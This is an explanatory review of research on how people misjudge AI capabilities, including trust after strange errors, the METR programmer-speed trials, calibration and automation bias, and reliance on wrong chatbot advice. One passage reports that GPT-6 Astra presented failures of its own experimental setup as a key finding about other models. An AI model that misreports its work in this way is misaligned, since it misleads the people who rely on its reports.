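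In one experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable mistakes for one group and stranger mistakes for the other. The group that saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of them used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group. This last difference is in the same direction but less reliable, because it compares only about six people with fifteen.

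Dreyfuss and Raux interpret this as an overreaction, since most of Dewey's answers are very useful and a strange mistake is weaker evidence about a chatbot's competence than about a person's. Strange mistakes are also less worrying because they are easier to notice than plausible ones. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food knows at once that something has gone wrong. In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggests that when developers train a model, they could take account of how much each kind of mistake damages trust. This might keep more people using a good chatbot, but it could also make the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

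### From one subject to another

When people generalise from a model's performance on one task to another, they consider whether the tasks seem to need the same knowledge, as well as how difficult they are. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, literature, arithmetic and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate.

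For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, doesn't affect what people expect of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to produce a change, and tested whether a program could predict from the text which of them did. BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they trained on the judgements, reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a formula based only on whether the first answer was right. People thus generalise in fairly consistent ways. BERT's predictions also suggest that people react more to errors, with an average predicted probability of a change of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

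These habits can make a more capable model riskier to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all of mathematics, and may end up with more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic. The researchers also found odder failures in real models. Meta's Llama-2 correctly worked out one player's position after a series of swaps in a football match, then failed on a nearly identical question about another player.

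To see how much this matters, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their answers:

$$\ell_{\alpha}(y,b)=y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the person's estimated probability that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Each α corresponds to a threshold of α/(1 + α) for using the model, so α = 1 means using it when b is above 50%, and α = 99 raises the threshold to 99%. The researchers rescaled the average to run from zero to one.

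GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold, 0.569, but the worst at the 99% threshold, 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best score at the 99% threshold, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The numbers don't fully support this claim. With α = 99, nearly all of the score comes from the questions a model gets wrong, so 0.379 means that the average estimate for the questions GPT-4 failed was about 62%, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. BERT produced these estimates by imitating human judgement, and no participant decided whether to use any of the models. The score also averages over each model's own wrong answers, so it leaves out the benefit of giving fewer of them. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that GPT-4's failures were no easier to foresee than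 those of much weaker models.

Later research suggests that even specialists take a risk when they generalise from one task to others in the same subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied widely between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, and that knowledge of the subject did not explain the variation. A researcher who checks that a model can predict one survey answer therefore learns little about whether it can predict another.

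Asking a model what it can do isn't reliable either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that language models were too confident about which tasks they could solve and stayed too confident even after repeated failures, although some of Anthropic's Claude models became considerably more cautious.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists studied how people react to a machine's mistakes before chatbots became common. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, which looks like the opposite. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

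The two findings are compatible if people expect a lot of algorithms but lose faith quickly when they see a mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux found high expectations in their mathematics study, where people predicted 80% success for ChatGPT and 64% for a random person. They suggest that projection may explain some of the conflict, because it can push estimates too high or too low depending on which tasks people see. This is plausible but untested. The Dewey experiment comes closest to a test, but it had no comparison group that saw a human adviser give the same useless answers, so it doesn't show whether people would have forgiven a human more easily.

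Algorithm aversion is reasonable when a user has seen a few errors, knows little else about the algorithm and has a decent alternative. It becomes underreliance when the algorithm still does better than whatever the user turns to instead.

### Slogans that make models seem weaker than they are

People also hold beliefs about AI that don't come from watching it succeed or fail. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) examines popular accounts of how models work. These accounts can mislead people, much like the common belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Lin argues that each account is partly true but treats one feature of the technology as a description of the whole.

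Several common claims about language models lead people to underestimate them. The best known, that a model is "just autocomplete", describes only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Developers then train it further and often connect it to a search engine or let it run programs and use the results, so we can't judge what such a system can do from its original training task. Models also aren't limited to producing the average of the internet, as a second claim has it. Lin points out that bland writing depends partly on the settings and instructions a company chooses, and that other choices give different text. Models do sometimes reproduce memorised passages word for word, but they also combine material in new ways, so a third claim, that they merely repeat memorised text, is wrong.

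The belief about understanding can mislead people in either direction. Some take fluent writing as a sign of a human-like mind and so expect human-like judgement. Others decide that a model understands nothing and so can't do demanding work. Lin recommends asking which tasks a system does reliably, which people can answer without settling what understanding is. The remaining misconceptions are that a chatbot remembers everything about a user, or nothing, and that the later stages of training add a removable safety filter to a neutral core.

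Such beliefs can end up in official rules. Lin quotes a policy, in force in April 2026, in which the academic publisher SAGE warns that some models may lack knowledge because their training data stop at a certain year. This is correct for a model working alone, but many products can search for newer information. Lin analyzes ideas, however, and doesn't measure how many people hold each belief or how much it lowers their estimates of what a model can do.

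### A belief can go out of date in months

Even a correct belief about what AI can do may soon be out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI systems attempt real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. An attempt succeeds if human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. AI systems have improved faster at games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

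News of such changes spreads slowly, even among people who follow the subject. In November 2026, a reader commenting on an article about AI and office work still cited 2.5% as the best result on the Remote Labor Index, four months after the figure had risen more than sixfold.

People who gave up on AI after an early disappointment are likely to be even further behind because, like the manager who uses no AI, they get no new evidence from using it. Dreyfuss and Raux extend their model to let the technology improve over time, and find that people who project adopt it too late, then use it for too much. Real people are less isolated than the manager in the model because they also hear about AI from colleagues and the news. But they often hear about successes on hard tasks, and projection leads people to read too much into those.

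Regular users can miss progress too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the company's Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that it is better mainly at long, difficult tasks. Someone who tests each new model by asking for a recipe or a polite email would see little change.

### Open problems solved, office tasks failed

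By late 2026, AI systems were solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes how a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. The newsletter Latent Space gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. We would expect a person who could do this to handle ordinary office research easily.

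Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that the group sets for its employees. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

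In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. A user who looked only at the index would not have known this.

These tasks come from a single organisation and were graded by its own demanding standard. A model can fall short of that standard and still save an employee time. Models also did better on clearly defined work than on work that called for judgement. Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Hong and colleagues say the group now partly automates that step.

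Models' weaknesses have also changed. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a research review, described models that succeeded at Olympiad mathematics but failed at tasks that people find trivial. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors. Asked to recreate a demanding literature course from 1941, Fable 5.2 produced a website in which Mollick found no major factual errors. But the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game, and the model identified neither problem until Mollick pointed it out. These are one user's impressions, but they suggest that trick questions, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", do not test for the weaknesses that remain.

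In late 2025, AI almost never completed a freelance project to a professional standard. The best models now manage about one project in six, so someone who still relies on the earlier result would underestimate them. The same person would overestimate GPT-6 Astra if they assumed that it could run a small pilot experiment because it can prove new theorems.

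## Do experience and knowledge of AI protect people from misjudging it?

Three kinds of experience might help people judge AI. The first is skill in the task, which may let a doctor who asks a chatbot about a sore calf see at once that the answer is wrong. The second is technical knowledge of AI, which an engineer who trains language models has. The third is practice in using AI, which a student gains by using ChatGPT every day for two years. A person can have one kind without the others. The engineer may know nothing about medicine, and the student may believe that the chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

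Skill in a task helps people check individual AI answers, as Palod and colleagues found with people who already knew how to solve the problems. But skilled people can still badly misjudge how much AI improves their own work.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 16 programmers, run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The programmers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had an average of five years' experience with their project.

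The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, that took about two hours each. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The forecasts implied that a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. After the trial, the programmers believed it had taken about 80 minutes, but it had taken 119. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and even at 2% their later estimate would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

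They could predict fairly well which jobs would take longer, as their forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). Judging the effect of AI was harder, probably because they did each job only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and people may remember an easier job as a shorter one.

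Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and wrote it by hand.

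The slowdown seemed to be larger on work the programmers knew well, although the evidence comes from only half of the trial. This makes sense because an expert who can do a job quickly has less to gain from help. The programmers also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay, and the AI lacked this information. Their expertise made the AI less useful to them, and they didn't account for this.

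### The second METR trial

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, which it described the following February (METR, 2026). In the table, a plus sign means that work took longer with AI, and a minus sign means that it took less time.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
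| Follow-up, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up estimates point to a speedup, but their intervals include zero. Secondary accounts have misreported the direction. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, says that the estimate for the original programmers was essentially unchanged, but it went from 19% more time to 18% less.

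METR considers the new data very weak evidence of how much AI now helps, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Programmers who ran several AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

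If the missing tasks are the ones that AI speeds up most, the true speedup is larger than the estimates. METR thinks this is likely, and its conversations with participants also suggest that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. This argument relies partly on the judgement of programmers, who were wrong about AI's effect in the first trial. But people can misjudge the average effect and still know which tasks AI helps with most, and a cut from 20 hours to two is hard to miss.

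A programmer who said in both years that AI saved 20% of their time would have been far off in early 2025. By the follow-up, they might have been about right without having learned anything, because the tools had improved.

### Beginners and experts who receive wrong advice

Skill also affects how people respond when an AI makes a mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, compared with 46% for the most experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong.

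AI can also help beginners more with one part of a job than with another. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI for work outside their expertise. AI helped all of them equally to come up with ideas, but when they carried out the work, those whose skills were furthest from the field did 13% worse than the field's experts. A beginner who judged the AI by its help with ideas would expect too much of it when carrying out the work.

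### Knowing one's own ability

People need to know how accurate their own judgment is to decide whether to follow an AI. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time. If the person thinks they are right 85% of the time, they will often overrule the AI when they should follow it. Someone who is also right 60% of the time, but is aware of this, will follow the AI more often and do better.

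Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested this with 732 people. Each saw 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Some, chosen at random, also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

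An answer above 50% counted as "over 21". Ability was the share of photographs a person classified correctly without AI, and confidence was the probability they gave to the answer they favoured. Calibration was the gap between the two averages, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

$$C=-\,\bigl|\text{average confidence}-\text{accuracy}\bigr|$$

The best score is zero. This measure is less strict than the expected calibration error (ECE), and Chloe, whose errors cancelled out, would get a perfect score. Caplin and colleagues report that their results also hold with other measures.

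The researchers measured ability and calibration on one set of photographs and the gain from AI on another. If they had used the same set for both, people who guessed badly by chance without AI would have looked weak and then seemed to improve a lot with AI, even if it hadn't helped them.

People with low ability gained more from AI. Among people of equal ability, those with better calibration gained more. An increase of one standard deviation in calibration raised the benefit of AI by 20%. The study later appeared in *Management Science*. The journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports in its summary, *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), that AI raised accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points on average, and by nearly 10 for people with low ability and good calibration.

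People with low ability had the most to gain from AI, but they also tended to be less well calibrated about their own ability, so many didn't know how much they needed help. AI reduced the gap between strong and weak performers by 34%, compared with 61% in a simulation where everyone knew their own ability.

The simulation assumes that calibration itself produces the larger gains, but the experiment can't establish this because the researchers measured people's calibration without changing it. Well-calibrated people may also have been more careful or better with probabilities. An earlier experiment, *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), tried to change people's calibration. When participants in the calibrated group disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever was more confident, and their final accuracy was higher than the AI's 75%. But they had already scored 78% before seeing its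 advice, so better use of the AI explains only part of their success.

### The same idea among radiologists

Judging ages from photographs takes no training, unlike reading chest X-rays. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also worked on the photograph study, looked for the same pattern in public data on 227 radiologists who had examined chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Martin compared the radiologists' diagnoses with the average judgement of five expert radiologists.

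The average radiologist had much less to gain. AI raised accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%, partly because radiologists tend to combine the AI's probability badly with their own judgement. Radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 percentage points more from AI than others of similar calibration. Those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 points more than others of similar accuracy.

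Both results agree with the photograph study, but the one for calibration is fragile. In two of the three experimental designs, the effect of calibration was not statistically significant on its own. It was also smaller and no longer significant when Martin used the ECE instead. Neither study tried to change people's calibration, so the result doesn't show that training would help radiologists.

### Does it help to know how AI works?

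Becker and colleagues also asked 54 specialists in machine learning and 34 in economics to predict the result of the first METR trial. The specialists received a detailed description of the set-up and could earn money for an accurate forecast. The machine-learning specialists predicted that work would take 38% less time with AI and the economists predicted 39% less, so both groups were further off than the programmers in the trial. Knowing how the models worked gave the machine-learning specialists no visible advantage over the economists. Both groups had reason to expect a speedup, because earlier experiments with simpler programming tasks had found that AI made people 21% to 56% faster.

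Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, studied technical knowledge more directly. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. Each problem had a ChatGPT window beside it, and participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. They scored 13.0 on average but thought they had scored 16.5. A large group who had solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5.

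The researchers then repeated the experiment with 452 people, 245 with ChatGPT and 207 without, and promised them extra money for an accurate estimate of their own score.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate of own score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The group without AI overestimated its score by just as much. Both groups were about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with average AUCs of 0.62 and 0.61. The university announced the research under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, but the second experiment doesn't support that claim. People overestimated themselves on these problems with or without ChatGPT, and the money didn't prevent this.

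Participants who used ChatGPT also filled in a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI. Those who claimed more technical understanding scored no better than the others but overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments. In the second experiment, they were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

A correlation of 0.2 is weak and accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and people who tend to think well of themselves will probably rate both their knowledge and their score highly. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They didn't give the questionnaire to the group without AI, so we can't tell whether the same people would also have overestimated themselves without ChatGPT. The result is a reason not to rely on people who say they understand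 AI, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes anyone's judgement worse.

Fernandes and colleagues also looked for the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people who do worst at a task overestimate themselves most. They conclude that it disappears when people use ChatGPT, but it does so only in a statistical model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from a lack of insight into one's own skill. In the raw figures for the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated its score by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. ChatGPT also did much of the work, and most scores were close to the 13.65 it achieved alone. A person's score with ChatGPT is therefore a poor measure of how well they reason, and the experiments can't show whether good reasoners are better at judging AI-assisted work.

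### Why people who know less may want AI more

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, which is not what we might expect if technical knowledge goes with overconfidence. In most of their studies, they measured knowledge of AI with objective tests of 17 or 25 questions. Students who scored lower were more willing to use AI for their assignments, and in another study people who scored lower reported having used AI more often over the previous six months. A comparison of 27 countries showed the same pattern. Executives at an insurance company expected the reverse, as all 36 had said that they would market AI products to customers who knew more about AI.

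People who knew less about AI were keener to use it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. Yet they rated AI as less capable and less ethical than people who knew more did, and they feared it more. Tully and colleagues found that AI seemed more magical to them when it did these tasks. Someone who knows how a program can judge a joke by finding patterns in text feels less awe. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more were keener to use AI.

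The two sets of findings are compatible because willingness to use AI is different from accuracy in judging the result. For example, someone who knows little about AI might ask a chatbot to write a wedding speech because its ability to do so seems magical. Someone who knows a lot might see nothing magical in it and write the speech alone, but use the chatbot for a set of logic problems and overestimate how many of its answers are right. Tully and colleagues also tested what people knew, while Fernandes and colleagues asked people how much they knew, and the two can differ considerably.

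The effect of knowing about AI may also depend on how much people know. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make people more inclined to follow its mistakes. A single correlation, such as the 0.2 in the logic experiments, would not show this pattern.

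### Practice that doesn't correct mistakes

Regular use of AI often gives people little information about whether their beliefs about it are right. The programmers in the first METR trial showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. In the first logic experiment, participants' average estimate of how many problems ChatGPT could solve alone rose from 16.5 before the test to 17.7 after it, further above the true figure of 13.65. (A few people must have entered impossible numbers above 20, so both averages are somewhat inflated.) Nobody told them which answers were wrong, so fluent explanations looked like correct answers.

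*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,691 people, on practice with much simpler tasks. These included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and writing a short thank-you message. People who only stated their preference chose AI 33% of the time. Another group, who did the tasks and could use GPT-4o, used it 47% of the time.

People predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, a saving that could easily be due to chance. They predicted quite accurately how long a task would take without AI (99 seconds, when it took 94), but expected it to take 43 seconds with AI when it took 86. On the easier tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower.

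The main delay was writing the prompt, which took people 49 seconds on average. A more capable model wouldn't remove this delay, so the result may hold for chatbots newer than GPT-4o. The result doesn't apply to longer tasks, where a prompt of the same length can replace hours of work. AI also reduced mental effort, although by less than people expected, and some people may reasonably prefer an easier task to a quicker one.

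In the last experiment, participants first did two tasks, either with AI or alone, and then chose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, while those who had started alone used it for 27.7%. The participants who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that the easy tasks were quicker to do alone, so using AI made people's beliefs about its speed less accurate. But participants had only a few minutes of practice and never saw how long the tasks had taken, so we can't assume that months of use would have the same effect.

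Over a longer period, people with more practice at least report larger benefits. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, while their median estimates of its effect on the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger increases in value. They may have learned to use it well, they may use it more because it suits their work, or they may have become more overconfident. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

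Some of the largest claims were probably exaggerated. METR looked into seven people who had said on at least two questions that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. It could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the trial in which programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and METR leans weakly towards the view that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate. If so, they benefited from knowing about a specific mistake people make about AI, which is different from knowing how AI works. But METR also notes that its employees may have overcorrected, or may do work that AI speeds up less.

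## What happens to people's decisions when the AI is wrong?

To measure how an AI's wrong answers affect people's decisions, researchers need to know which answers are wrong and what people would have decided without the AI. The simplest way to learn both is to give some people no AI and give others an AI whose answers include errors the researchers planted.

Shaw and Nave studied this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

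Participants could use or ignore a GPT-4o chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. Those 121 solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Both figures include puzzles for which they never opened the chat, almost half of the total. When they did open it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

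Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They count anyone who consults the chatbot and then gives its wrong answer as having surrendered. But some of these people would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first. People without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, probably often with that same answer.

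The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of harm because it excludes the mistakes people would have made without the chatbot. But it understates the effect of consulting the chatbot, since people didn't open the chat for every puzzle. If they did as well as the group without a chatbot when they left the chat closed, their accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where they opened it.

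The chatbot also made people more confident in their answers, with an average confidence of 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people without it. Since about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall. Both groups overrated themselves, by about 26 percentage points with the chatbot and 20 without. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not clearly less confident.

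### Time limits, money and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone did one puzzle alone, as a baseline, and the rest with the chatbot. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle people did alone, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the puzzles with the chatbot. On average, the chatbot therefore raised accuracy by about 5 points without the limit and about 6 points with it.

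The averages don't show how much worse people did when the chatbot was wrong. People who had a time limit and used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Some of these failures may be people running out of time, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often, at 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Overall, they were better at telling right advice from wrong when deciding whether to follow it, with an AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.54.

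We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback. The feedback also showed people that the chatbot was often wrong, which users of real chatbots rarely find out so quickly.

Wrong advice still lowered the rewarded group's accuracy by about 19 points, from 64.2% alone to 45.5%. The other group's accuracy fell by about 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%, although the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The reward and feedback made people better at solving the puzzles on their own, so they had more correct answers to lose when they followed wrong advice.

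Participants in this experiment also rated their confidence after each answer. Their confidence averaged 82.2% with the chatbot and 77.5% without it, and was about the same whether the chatbot's advice was right or wrong.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Outside the laboratory, people can often decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how AI affects this choice.

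Researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few people know such details, and little text online mentions them. The language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered the questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for the AI's answer declined only 3%. When no money was at stake, people without AI gave correct answers 27.5% of the time across the experiments that measured correctness, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, about two and a half times as high, although the paper's abstract describes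 confidence as nearly doubling.

In the last three experiments, some participants won 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither won nor lost anything for declining. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries at the top of search results.

| Experiment | AI's answer | Declined, no money at stake | Declined, money at stake | Correct, no money at stake | Correct, money at stake |
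|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Third | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Fourth | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Fourth | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Fifth | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Fifth | Automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Having money at stake made people with AI somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, they asked for its answer on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. They also gave more correct answers, but still only about half as many as people without AI. In the third experiment, people declined to answer unusually rarely, perhaps because asking people to rate their confidence in an answer encourages them to give one.

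From the averages in the fourth experiment, we estimate that over six questions with money at stake, a person would lose about 3 cents without AI and about 36 cents with it. A person who declined every question would lose nothing.

With these payments, it makes sense for people to answer only when they are more than 50% sure. When money was at stake in the third experiment, people with AI were 73.5% confident on average. Answering mostly made sense given that confidence, but the confidence was much too high. People without AI were only 37.7% confident on average but declined just 21% of the questions, so they also answered questions they should have declined.

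### How accurate must an AI be to help?

Shaw and Nave's figures let us calculate how often an AI must be right before access to it raises people's accuracy. Let A be their accuracy alone, R their accuracy when the AI is right, and W their accuracy when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, people with access to it have an average accuracy of pR + (1 − p)W. This equals A when

$$p=\frac{A-W}{R-W}$$

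The first experiment gives (45.8 − 31.5)/(71.0 − 31.5), or about 36%. Rounding the three accuracies to 46%, 71% and 31% before dividing gives 37.5%.

| Experiment and group | Alone | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

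Judging from the published standard errors, the margin of error is about 10 points either way for the first of these estimates and nearly 20 for the other two, so the difference between the groups in the third experiment may be due to chance. Still, we should expect the break-even point to rise as people get better at a task, because they have less to gain from right advice (nothing, if they already solve every puzzle alone) and more to lose from wrong advice.

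An AI that was right 90% of the time would raise the first group's accuracy from 46% to about 67%, if people used it as they did in the experiment. The same calculation isn't possible for the film experiments because they had no condition in which the AI was usually right.

### Was it unreasonable to follow the advice?

Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following an AI is usually rational, but they argue that their participants' refusal to say "I don't know" can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who has found chatbots mostly right about facts has reason to expect a right answer about a film. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. Where no money was at stake,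 there was also no penalty for a wrong answer, so participants had no reason to leave a question blank.

The fall in correct answers is better evidence of poor judgement, because some people must have given up an answer they would have got right alone. Marcoccia and colleagues note that advice that conflicts with people's own memory should normally make them less confident, but people with AI were much more confident. This suggests that they gave the AI too much weight, although the researchers didn't record first answers, so we don't know how many people had a different answer in mind.

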